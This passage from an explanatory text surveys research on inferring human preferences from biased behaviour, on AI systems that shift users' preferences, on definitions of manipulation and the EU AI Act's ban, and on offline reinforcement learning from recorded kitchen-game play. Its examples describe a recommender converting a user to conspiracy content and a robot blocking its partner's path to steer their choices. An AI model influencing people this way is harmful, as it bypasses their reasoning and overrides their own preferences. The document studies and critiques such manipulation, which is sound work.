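The lunch could also mean that the walker really prefers doughnuts and that the plan to eat salad was the mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of observed behaviour can rule out such interpretations. They describe a person as a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns the reward into a policy and contains all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the policy, $\pi = p(R)$. Any reward function is compatible with the observed policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and output $\pi$.

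Such planners are contrived, and scientists normally prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argued that preferring simpler explanations does not help. Three absurd explanations of the lunch are among the simplest. In one, the walker wants nothing and follows a fixed routine. In another, the walker values each step because it is the step they take, and never looks ahead. In the third, the walker hates every step they take and always picks the worst one available. A program for any of these needs little more than a description of what the walker does, which every explanation must contain. A sensible explanation needs a longer program because it must also specify how strong each bias is and where it applies.

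Every explanation also has an opposite of about the same length, in which the reward and the planner both change sign. For example, the opposite of a walker who likes salad and pursues it fairly well is a walker who dislikes salad and pursues what they dislike. A robot that acted on the opposite explanation would work against the person.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a poker hand. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and believe, based on the odds, that Bob's hand is weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that his hand is stronger. Her call is rational in both cases, even though the two rewards are exact opposites. Watching Alice play when she knew Bob's cards would help in practice, but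 only because we already assume a lot about how people pursue what they want.

The first result is nearly trivial if any planner is allowed, and the claim that sensible explanations take longer programs rests on informal reasoning. The mirror-image argument is harder to dismiss because it requires only a language in which a minus sign adds little to a program's length.

The problem matters particularly for systems that influence people. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and infers from their purchases that they like the product. They suggest that an action overrides someone's preferences when it puts them in a situation where their own choices serve those preferences badly. By that test, sending the walker past the doughnut shop overrides their preferences if they prefer salad, but not if they prefer doughnuts. Applying the test therefore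 requires knowing the person's preferences, and behaviour alone cannot reveal them.

### Adding assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers have to add "normative assumptions" about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People evidently share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

A designer could assume that people have a particular bias, but the wrong assumption can lead a system to strange conclusions about what they want. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A system that assumed hyperbolic discounting instead might infer that the student enjoys writing through the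 night, and delete the draft so that they can enjoy writing it again.

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. Because this still allows that the person wants the opposite of what they seem to want and plans to get the least of it, they also assumed either that the observer already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal. They trained a neural network to reproduce a simulated person's choices in small grid worlds, then searched for the rewards that would make the network choose as the person did. When they assumed the person was close to optimal, they first trained the network to plan optimally and then let it adapt.

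Each method's score was the share of the available reward that a robot could earn by planning with the inferred preferences. Averaged over twelve kinds of simulated person, the score was 67% when choices were assumed to be optimal and 80% when they were assumed to be Boltzmann-rational. Learning the planner scored about 90% with some known rewards and 86% with the near-optimal start. Without either assumption, the same method scored about 3%, so engineers can actually run into the failure that the impossibility argument describes.

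When the simulated person chose optimally, an exact planner scored 98%, while the learned planners scored about 86% or 87% because the network planned only approximately. The exact planner also did well when the person was biased but made no random errors, probably because most of these simulated people still ended up at the best location. When the person did make random errors, the exact planner's score fell as low as 9%. Shah and colleagues recommend combining learning from data with what psychologists already know about particular biases.

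### The cost of a wrong model

A bias can make preferences easier to infer. The walker who gave in to the doughnut revealed that the salad was worth between 1.5 and 3 times as much as the doughnut. An unbiased walker would have gone straight to the salad, revealing only that it was worth more than the doughnut.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found this effect across many biases. They simulated people who were, for example, short-sighted, overoptimistic or too confident of their control over events, in small random environments with 64 possible sets of preferences. When the observer had the correct model of the person, every type of bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses could be more informative than perfect rationality.

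In Chan and colleagues' driving example, a driver who plans far ahead merges between two cars whatever speed they prefer, so merging reveals almost nothing about their preference. A short-sighted driver's choice reveals more, because one who cares a lot about speed swings off the road to overtake, while one who cares less merges. Chan and colleagues measured how much an observer learned about which of four preferences a simulated driver had, on a scale where certainty would be 1.39. The observer learned 0.70 from drivers who planned three steps ahead and 0.004 from those who planned seven.

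The benefit depends on having the right model. When Chan and colleagues applied a Boltzmann model to people with other biases, the results were sometimes worse than the initial guess. In one grid, a short-sighted person settled for a small reward because a larger one lay beyond their planning horizon. Under the Boltzmann model, this choice was evidence that the distant reward was not much larger.

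An approximate model recovered much of the loss. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength did far better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. Even an observer who mistook one kind of short-sightedness for another did better than one who ignored short-sightedness. These results are encouraging for designers, but they come entirely from simulated people. Chan and colleagues chose simulation partly because checking an inferred preference against a real person's true one requires assumptions about that person's biases.

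Every model of real people will be somewhat wrong, and even a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred preferences. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a preference $\theta$ makes them favour low numbers when it is near 0 and high numbers when it is near 1. An observer sees the person pick 1 and infers that $\theta$ is near 1. In fact $\theta$ is near 0, and the person picked 1 because they greatly overrate a tiny range of numbers around it. Because that range is so small, the observer's model of the person is almost perfect on average, even though the estimate of $\theta$ is as wrong as it could be.

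They consider such cases unlikely, because the quirk has to sit exactly where the observer happened to look. Under two conditions, they also proved a reassuring result. If $\theta^*$ is the person's true preference, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred one, $\pi^*$ the person's policy and $\tilde\pi$ the model's, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi\big)\right]$$

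$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's predictions are from the person's actual behaviour, averaged over the situations the person encounters. As the model improves, the limit on the error falls in proportion to $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$.

The first condition is that exactly one set of preferences fits the data best. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object that this condition fails in most real cases. The second condition, strong log-concavity, is that the logarithm of an action's probability, as a function of the person's preferences $\theta$, curves downwards everywhere by at least an amount set by $c$. An action therefore cannot be likely at low and high values of $\theta$ but unlikely in between.

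A sophisticated walker can break the second condition. Suppose the doughnut on the direct road is still worth 6, and a quiet street also reaches the salad in six steps. If the salad is worth 8, the walker takes the direct road and buys a doughnut. If it is worth 14, they take the quiet street because they know they would give in at the doughnut shop. If it is worth 20, they take the direct road again because they know they would resist. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan give a similar counterexample in a three-by-three grid, and warn that relying on the bound where its conditions fail could produce very bad inferences without anyone noticing.

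The bound can also be so loose that it rules out almost nothing. If a person's discount factor is 0.95 and the model assumes 0.98, with five possible actions and rewards of up to 3, the paper's formula for this kind of error limits the divergence to 900.

The experiments by Hong, Bhatia and Dragan are more reassuring than their theory. Ten people played Lunar Lander, in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and often crashed because they did not allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a clone to imitate this play and treated it as the true human. They then inferred the pad's position using models that mixed the clone with a near-optimal player in different proportions. The error shrank as the clone's share grew, with no sudden failures. But only one number was unknown, and increasing the clone's share always moved the model directly towards the correct one.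 A designer improving a model by guesswork can't rely on each change doing that.

The two conditions therefore seem reasonable for a narrow task with one or two unknowns, but unrealistic for someone's preferences in general. Skalse and Abate also reject the measure of error, because it treats doubling every reward as a large error even though the ranking of policies stays the same, and it treats two sets of tiny rewards with opposite signs as close together. Using a measure based on how rewards rank policies, they found that very mild errors in the human model can lead to very large errors in the inferred preferences. Their analysis is mathematical, so it does not show how often real people's biases have this effect.

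Some models of human choice are more robust to error than others. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) summarises earlier work which found that assuming optimal choices was not robust to any errors, while assuming Boltzmann rationality was robust to quite a range of them. But *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that a wide class of human models is not robust to a wrong discount factor.

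That last result seems to conflict with Chan and colleagues' finding that a bias of the right type but the wrong strength still helps, probably because their observer had less to rule out. It chose among 64 possibilities and knew which locations could carry a reward, while the mathematical result concerns guarantees over a far wider range of rewards. A designer who can list the plausible goals in advance has a much easier problem.

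### Steering people towards a revealing choice

Ghose and colleagues start from such a list. In their cooking task, a person and a robot take turns to prepare one of 30 dishes, and only the person knows which. For each goal $g$, the robot has a set of plausible ways to pursue it, which together give a probability for each next action, $\bar\pi_g$. The robot looks for situations where these predictions differ most, by adding up the differences between every pair of goals:

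$$M(s) = \sum_{i<j} D\big(\bar\pi_{g_i}(\cdot \mid s),\, \bar\pi_{g_j}(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

Ghose and colleagues use the term "critical decision point" for a situation with a high total. The robot looks a few moves ahead and chooses an action that is useful for many dishes but leaves the person with a choice that reveals which dish they want. For example, if the dish could be oatmeal or a parfait, the robot fetches a spoon, which suits both. The person then has to fetch either salt for the oatmeal or sugar for the parfait.

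In simulation, the method added an average of 0.70 steps to recipes that take 18.7 steps. A robot that tried to learn as much as possible from each move added 7.02 steps, and one that mainly updated its beliefs from what it saw added 11.0. The method also worked in a game of hide-and-seek, where the robot startled the hider into fleeing, then moved out of sight and watched which way the hider went next.

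These tests gave the robot a nearly correct model of the human. The simulated cooks followed the same recipe structures that generated the robot's training data, and the simulated hiders chose their routes from the set the robot already had. In the trials with physical robots, one of the researchers played the human. The method assumes that people have a fixed goal and, as Ghose and colleagues acknowledge, that they act rationally and make no mistakes.

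Those assumptions matter most at a critical decision point, because the robot draws a strong conclusion from one action. Suppose it thinks a person is equally likely to be making oatmeal, which needs salt, or a parfait, which needs sugar. If it expects people to fetch the right ingredient 99% of the time, it becomes 99% sure of oatmeal when the person fetches salt. If people pick up the wrong jar one time in ten, it should be only 90% sure. Waiting for a second ingredient that also points to oatmeal would make it about 99% sure again, provided that the person's errors are independent. Someone who wrongly believes that oatmeal is made with sugar and a parfait with salt will fetch the wrong jar every time, so their errors are not independent.

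## Deciding which influence is acceptable

Even a system that knew exactly what a person wanted would need a rule for acting on that knowledge. The rule "do what the person prefers" is not enough when the system can change those preferences, as it could with Bob and the conspiracy content. The designer has to decide whether the system should serve Bob's current preferences or the ones he would have after the system influenced him.

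### Rewards that change with the person

A *Markov decision process* combines the states $S$ and actions $A$ of reinforcement learning with a rule $T$ for how actions change the state and one fixed reward function. In their 2024 paper on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues extend this to a *dynamic-reward* Markov decision process:

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, \{R_\theta\} \rangle, \qquad T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

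Each $\theta$ in the set $\Theta$ is a "cognitive state", meaning anything about the person that affects how they rate the system's actions, including their beliefs, emotions and preferences. $R_\theta$ gives the ratings of someone in that state. Because $T$ covers $\theta$ as well as $s$, an action can change how the person rates things. The process is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best according to every $\theta$ that the system could bring about.

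Bob's case is ambiguous in this sense. At each step, the system either shows him conspiracy content, which gives him the influenced view, or leaves him alone, which returns him to his original view. He rates the two actions as follows.

| Bob's view | Leave him alone | Show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system adds up Bob's ratings, each based on the view he holds at that step. Showing him the content scores −100 at the first step and +100 at each later step, while leaving him alone scores 10 at every step. Over $H$ steps the totals are $100(H-2)$ and $10H$, so showing him the content scores higher whenever there are more than two steps. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning have roughly this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants when they click.

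If the penalty were raised from −100 to −1,000 to reflect how much Bob would hate this, influencing him would still yield a higher total reward once the horizon reached 13 steps. Bob's original self could exaggerate further to block the influence at any horizon, but his influenced self could then exaggerate in reply. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting.

Adding up ratings can favor influence even when a person's original and altered views both prefer inaction at every step. In another of their examples, the original view gives 5 to inaction and 0 to influence, while the altered view gives 25 to inaction and 20 to influence. Over three steps, inaction totals 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping totals 45 (0, then 20, then 25). The system gains by moving the person into a state where every rating is higher. That would be an improvement only if a rating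 of 20 from one version of a person means more satisfaction than a rating of 5 from another, and the ratings alone don't establish that.

### Keeping people as they were

One option is to judge every step by the person's initial preferences. If Bob starts with his original view, the system never shows him conspiracy content. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the designers record his preferences, the best policy by this standard is to show him such content forever. If he lost interest, the system would try to win him back. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking Bob again every few months might not help, because if the system had kept him in that state, he would probably repeat his earlier answer.

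A system that serves someone's initial preferences can also change that person for the worse. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek most wants to be a poet, although he would be unhappy as one. A system that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he now dislikes every day of it.

Their version of the kitchen game shows both problems. The human partner enjoys some jobs more than others, and gets a bonus of $\theta$ for each onion put in a pot and $1-\theta$ for each plate of soup delivered. Doing a job makes the partner like it more, so each onion moves $\theta$ halfway to 1 and each delivery moves it halfway to 0. A soup takes three onions but only one plate, so a partner who loves adding onions can earn a bonus of 3 per soup, compared with 1 for a partner who loves serving.

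Suppose the partner starts out caring only about serving. A robot that adds up the partner's current ratings has a reason to block the plates until the partner fetches onions instead. Fetching three onions raises $\theta$ from 0 to 0.875. A robot that uses the partner's initial preferences has a reason to block the onions, so that the partner doesn't start to care about fetching them.

### Eight ways to choose whose preferences count

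Some alternatives need a baseline, which Carroll and colleagues define as how the person's preferences would develop if the system did nothing. They say a policy influences someone if it causes any departure from this baseline, whether or not the change serves the system. The table compares the eight notions of alignment in their paper.

| Notion | Whose preferences count | Which influence it rewards | Where it fails |
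|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Changes that bring higher ratings later | Converts Bob if there are at least three steps |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to every step | Changes that make the person approve of what happened | Converts Bob even with a single step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Whatever serves the starting view | Locks in a bad start, and makes Derek a poet |
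| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Whatever serves those preferences | Cannot aim for better preferences, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, which must develop as they would without the system | None | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Changes that pay off at once | Serves clickbait, and cannot plan |
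| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Whatever serves that set | Someone has to choose the set, and a bad choice makes Derek a poet |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Changes that every version of the person rates at least as highly as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Final reward is the most permissive towards influence. One exposure turns Bob into someone who rates that exposure at 100, whereas leaving him alone earns only 10. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the usual way of training chatbots on human approval resembles this objective, because people judge a response after reading it.

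ParetoUD is their own proposal, and the letters "UD" stand for "unambiguously desirable". If $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect when $\theta$ does all the judging, the policy must satisfy

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that cannot be improved for one version of the person without making it worse for another. Bob's original view rates any exposure far below inaction, so the system must leave him alone. The rule does allow some influence. Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and every future Taylor agrees that staying stuck would be worst. The system may therefore encourage either career.

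In most of the paper's examples, however, the only policy that passes is inaction, which can be the wrong choice. For example, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she rates nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100. Bob's ratings are identical, yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone. No formula based only on the ratings can do both. A designer could add more detail about each case, but deciding which details matter is a moral judgement.

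These examples are tiny and use invented numbers, so they show that each notion can fail, but not how often it would. They are still enough to show that we can't expect one formula to be safe everywhere.

### Why a shorter horizon helps only partly

A system that plans only two steps ahead has no reason to convert Bob, which suggests limiting how far ahead systems plan. Shorter horizons help because a system cannot learn a ten-step campaign of persuasion if its training never runs for ten steps, and because influence that lowers reward at first may not have time to make up the loss. Carroll and colleagues also prove a partial converse for cases where a person can change once and never change back. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change, every optimal policy will cause the change once the horizon is long enough.

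But a short horizon also hides the later drawbacks of influence. Clickbait gets a click now but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations. A system that plans only one step ahead accounts for just the click, while planning further ahead may make clickbait no longer worthwhile. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. A longer horizon, though, could make it worthwhile to get users addicted, which takes many steps. In one constructed example from the paper's appendix, influence is worthwhile only if the system plans between 6 and 15 steps ahead, so either shortening or lengthening the horizon could remove the incentive.

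It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is planning. Suppose a recommender picks each video by predicting how long the user will keep watching in that session. It makes one choice at a time, but the prediction depends on the videos it will recommend later. Carroll and colleagues show that repeatedly retraining such a system on its own results can lead it to the same policy as long-horizon reinforcement learning, if its predictions become accurate and its users' behaviour stays stable. Neither condition is easy to meet in practice.

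### Tests for manipulation

Since the ratings cannot distinguish Bob from Diana, it makes sense to look at how a system influences people as well as at the result. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines four features that definitions of manipulation draw on: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an *incentive* to influence someone if doing so raises its reward in training. Identifying an incentive is useful because designers can often change it before anything goes wrong. An incentive does not show that the system has manipulated anyone, since the system may never discover the opportunity. Systems can also manipulate people without an incentive, for example by imitating manipulative writing in their training data.

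*Intent* distinguishes systematic influence from accidental influence. Carroll, Chan and colleagues say a system intends an influence if we can understand the system as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. They stress that this does not imply that the system is conscious or excuse its designers. One possible test is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts in a way that preserves its influence. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent, or on how much of it a definition should require.

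*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. If they know and agree, Carroll, Chan and colleagues call the influence persuasion, and if they know and don't agree, coercion. It is hard to decide what people have to know, since a user may be aware that a recommender exists without knowing what it optimises. Asking users whether a system changed them can also prompt them to say yes.

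Harm, like influence, has to be measured against a baseline, and the choice of baseline is contentious. For a social media feed, the baseline might be posts in chronological order, a competitor's feed or no feed at all. If people would have become more politically extreme without the system, it is unclear whether keeping them moderate harms them. Some researchers avoid the problem by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, but a program that chooses maths exercises to help students learn would then count as manipulative.

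*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, defines manipulation as influencing someone's decisions by deliberately bypassing or weakening their ability to reason. Deception is a special case, but a manipulator can also use true statements. For example, someone who wants a friend to miss a flight could tell them about recent plane crashes. A person may also know that a chatbot is openly playing on their fear of illness and still be unable to think clearly. This would count as manipulation under DeepMind's definition but might not under one based on covertness. DeepMind's definition seems better here, because knowing about a tactic doesn't always protect people from it.

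Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of harm. *Process harm* comes from trying to subvert someone's reasoning, and on their account it occurs even if the attempt fails. *Outcome harm* occurs when the attempt succeeds and the resulting change is against the person's interests. A chatbot that frightens someone into buying insurance they need has caused process harm but not outcome harm. The distinction is useful in practice because developers can look for manipulative tactics before release, while many outcomes appear only after people have used the system.

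### The robot in the way

A hard case for all of these tests is a robot that keeps blocking its partner's path to the onions until the partner switches to tomatoes, which earn the team double points. The robot has a clear incentive to do this because its reward is the team's score. If it tracks the partner's strategy and stops blocking once that strategy changes, that is also some evidence of intent. Researchers could test this further by opening a second route to the onions and seeing whether the robot moves to block that too.

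It is less clear whether the influence is covert. The partner can see the robot standing in the way, but may think it is clumsy or broken. If nobody has told the partner about the tomato bonus, the purpose of the blocking is hidden. If the partner worked out the purpose and still wanted onions, the influence would be closer to coercion. Carroll, Chan and colleagues cite a definition of coercion as reducing someone's acceptable choices to one, and blocking one of the kitchen's two ingredients does that.

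The outcome is good if the partner wants points, and bad if the partner was enjoying the onions and did not care about the score. The process bypasses the partner's reasoning more than it distorts it, because the partner never gets to consider whether double points are worth the change. Telling the partner about the bonus would achieve the same result by persuasion. This robot has a reasonable excuse for not doing so, since none of the game's six actions allows it to speak, but a chatbot or a robot that can talk does not.

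### What European law prohibits

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025. According to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, Article 5(1)(a) covers an AI system only if someone places it on the market, puts it into service or uses it, and it deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must also have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, and that distortion must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that distort behaviour by exploiting the vulnerabilities of a person or group.

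The law therefore bans a technique only if it is manipulative and causes significant harm. An honest argument is outside the ban even if it leads someone to ruin. Akbulut and colleagues used a lower threshold for harm in their own tests, partly because causing participants significant harm would be unethical, and partly because small harms to many people may add up to a large harm to society.

The European Commission published guidelines on the ban in February 2025. It noted in its announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), that they are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final word. In the guidelines, *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, the Commission calls for a narrow reading of the bans because violations carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million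 or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It also expects companies that offer general-purpose chatbots to build in safeguards before release if a chatbot is reasonably likely to manipulate people and cause significant harm.

"Significant harm" can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, lists relevant factors, including how severe and reversible the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether effects accumulate. The blocking robot would surely fall outside the ban, because making tomato soup causes no significant harm. Bob's case is harder to judge, because a regulator would have to show that the recommender used a prohibited technique and that becoming a conspiracy theorist harmed Bob or led him to harm others.

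Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act's ban on manipulation requires intent. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reads the guidelines as requiring that the system's provider or user intend significant harm, and infers that manipulation for the user's benefit may be legal. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reads them as requiring no human intent to deceive, as long as the system uses the prohibited techniques. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also concludes that the ban applies without intent to manipulate. This second reading fits the law better, because Article 5 covers techniques with the objective "or the effect" of distorting behaviour. A ban that depended on human intent would miss most systems that learn to influence people without anyone planning it. Manipulation for the user's benefit may still be legal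 under the second reading, because the ban excludes influence that is unlikely to cause significant harm, whatever anyone intended.

The guidelines also protect "lawful persuasion", which DLA Piper summarizes as presenting arguments or information in a way that appeals to reason and emotions while explaining the system's objectives and how it works. An AI trainer that told Diana why it was nudging her would probably qualify.

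### Steering people for their own good

Some systems have to influence people to be useful. A tutor has to change what students believe, and a therapy chatbot has to help its users change. Choosing not to influence people can also harm them, because it leaves their errors uncorrected. Emma Brunskill, a computer scientist at Stanford, argues in Science News Explores' *AI learned how to influence humans by watching a video game* that AI could help people who have a goal but don't know the best way to reach it, for example by using data from their health apps to nudge them.

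Micah Carroll, the lead author of the 2024 paper, replies in the same article that even a well-intentioned system may manipulate people in ways they dislike. Blocking someone's path may be fine in a video game, but it would be dangerous for an AI to block people's access to places or information because it had concluded that this was best for them. An AI that has to infer people's interests from flawed choices will often be wrong about what is best for them, but paternalism would be a concern even if it were right. Diana may know that exercise would make her feel better and still be entitled to an evening on the couch. Making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations, which saves lives, but it works partly because people don't bother to change the default. Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that some would call even this harmful, since it bypasses people's deliberation.

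Consent can resolve part of the dispute. A person who has requested nudges, understands how they work and can switch them off has little reason to call them paternalistic. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest asking people how they want a system to influence them, for instance how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and later asking whether they approve of the change. The earlier answer matters more, because Bob would approve of his conversion afterwards. Platforms that profit from attention, however, have an obvious reason not to ask.

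Consent given in advance can still conflict with what the person wants later. Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe Alice, who for health reasons tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. Obeying her would defeat the purpose of the original instruction, but refusing would override an adult's choice about what to eat. The assistant could agree to drop the rule from tomorrow, so that Alice keeps control of the rule but can't cancel it just because she is hungry. It would still have to refuse her today, though, and she would have to accept the delay when she first sets the rule.

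## Learning from recorded play to change a partner's next action

Leaving a plate within a partner's reach raises fewer questions about consent than blocking their path, and it is easier for a program to learn. The program only has to change the partner's next action, so it can treat the partner's habits as fixed. In their first experiment, Hong and colleagues tried to train a program to make such moves from recorded games between people, without a simulator of the kitchen. They recorded the games, rescored them for a new task, trained a network to estimate Q-values, and had the resulting policy play with real partners.

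### Recording and rescoring the games

The experiment used two floor plans. In Asymmetric Advantages, the players are better placed for different jobs. In Forced Coordination, neither player can serve a soup alone, so they have to pass things across a counter. For each floor plan, pairs of people played 20 standard games of 1,200 steps.

The kitchen game has simple rules, and most people soon settle on a sensible plan, so records of their play contain few examples of how people respond when a partner does something odd. Hong and colleagues therefore added five games in which one player earned a small bonus for moving ingredients onto counters. The other player did not know about the bonus, which led to failures of cooperation. These games supplied about 6,000 of the 30,000 recorded steps. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on this kind of variety. They think real records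 would contain it anyway, but the experiment does not test that.

The next step was to rescore the games. A record lists every state and action, so a program can work out what each step would have earned under a different scoring rule. Hong and colleagues used two altered tasks:

- *Human Deliver*, in Asymmetric Advantages, doubles the reward for a soup from 20 points to 40 if the robot's partner delivers it.
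- *Tomato Bonus*, in Forced Coordination, doubles the reward for a soup that contains only tomatoes.

Rescoring removes the bonus for moving ingredients and adds the new one without anyone having to play again, but it can't change how people played. People who did not know that tomato soup was worth double had no reason to make more of it, so their games score poorly under the new rule.

### Why copying people is not enough

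A clone that chooses each action as often as people did will earn roughly what they earned. If people put a plate beside their partner in 2% of the situations where it would help, the clone will do the same, however many points the move is worth, because cloning ignores rewards. A clone that always takes the most common action may do slightly better than the people it copies, since it avoids their random mistakes. But it will never put the plate beside its partner in those situations, because people usually did something else.

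*Filtered* cloning copies only the most successful games, which in this experiment were the ten with the highest total reward. The clone therefore imitates the best games rather than the average one. But because the filter selects whole games, it discards any excellent moves in low-scoring games, and the clone still copies the many wasted steps in high-scoring ones.

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, derived limits on how far each approach can fall short of the best policy. Let $N$ be the number of recorded steps, $|S|$ the number of possible states, and $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ the effective horizon, which is 100 steps when $\gamma$ is 0.99. $C^*$ measures how poorly the record covers the best policy. It equals 1 if the record comes from the best policy itself, and grows as the record contains less of what that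 policy would do. If a game's total reward is at most 1, the limits are as follows, leaving out constants and logarithms:

$$\text{cloning:}\quad \frac{(C^*-1)H}{2} + \frac{|S|H}{N}$$

$$\text{conservative offline learning:}\quad \sqrt{\frac{C^*|S|H}{N}} + \frac{C^*|S|H}{N}$$

Every term with $N$ in it shrinks as the record grows. The first term for cloning has no $N$, so recording more games of the same quality does not reduce it. Filtering can lower $C^*$ by removing bad games, but it also leaves less data to learn from.

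These are worst-case limits, and offline learning does not always do better in practice. On one simulated task, in which a robot arm had to open something and then grasp an object, a clone trained on expert runs succeeded 33% of the time. Offline learning from the same runs succeeded 23% of the time before tuning and 52% after. With an equal amount of data that included failed attempts, it succeeded 92% of the time, probably because the failures covered more situations.

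### Combining fragments of different games

Offline learning can do better than the people whose games were recorded because it can combine part of one game with part of another. Suppose in one game, a player puts a plate on the counter beside their partner, but time runs out before anyone uses it. In another game, a plate happens to be beside the partner, who picks it up and delivers a soup three steps later. Under Human Deliver, that delivery is worth 40 points.

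A program that judged the first player's move by what happened next in that game would give it a value of zero. Q-learning judges the move by the state it leads to, using the rule

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is any action the robot could take there. The game with the delivery shows that a state with a plate beside the partner can be worth $40 \times 0.99^3$, or about 38.8. Putting the plate down earns nothing immediately but leads to that state, so its Q-value is $0.99 \times 38.8$, or about 38.4. Repeating the update gives some of this value to the step before, and then to the step before that, until fetching the plate also looks worthwhile.

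Researchers call this *trajectory stitching*. It means nobody has to demonstrate the whole manoeuvre. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), a paper on scheduling, points out that the chance of producing a particular sequence through random play falls exponentially with its length. With six equally likely actions, a given ten-step sequence would occur about once in 60 million attempts. Stitching is harder for methods that imitate whole sequences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of Decision Transformer, which learns to continue a recorded game towards a requested score and may fail if no recorded game contains the full combination.

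The update takes the maximum only over the robot's actions. It treats the partner's response as part of how the kitchen changes, so the Q-values average over the recorded responses. If partners in the same situation took the plate seven times in ten and nothing useful followed the other three times, the state would be worth about 27.2 and putting the plate down about 26.9. The program therefore learns how people tend to respond without building a separate human model.

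For this to work, both games must contain the same state, or states so similar that the network gives them similar values. The state just after the first player puts the plate down has to match the state just before the other game's partner picks one up. Exact matches are rare because the players' positions, the pots and the items on the counters can all differ. Hong and colleagues made matches more likely by describing each state with 64 hand-made features, adapted from the original kitchen study by Carroll and colleagues. These include the robot's position relative to its partner, the closest plate, the pot and the serving area, so two plates on different counters can have similar feature values.

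The hand-made features probably matter a great deal with so few games, because the program doesn't have to learn that distances to plates and pots are important. A robot that works from camera images would need another way to recognise similar situations, and probably far more data.

Two situations can also look alike but differ in a way that matters. *ASTRO* (2025) warns that methods that match states by straight-line distance can join two places separated by an obstacle. In the kitchen, a plate two tiles from the partner may be within reach or on the far side of a counter. If the features don't distinguish these cases, the program may leave plates where nobody can get them.

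People's unrecorded thoughts can cause a similar mistake. The partner in the second game may have already decided to serve the soup and been on the way to get a plate. The partner would then have served it anyway, but the program would learn that a nearby plate makes people serve. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Human-Guided Human-Machine Interaction with Private Information* identifies this problem in a game where a person guides a machine. Because the data leave out the person's private information, standard methods give biased results, and adding more games of the same kind would not remove the bias.

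### Keeping guesses about untried actions low

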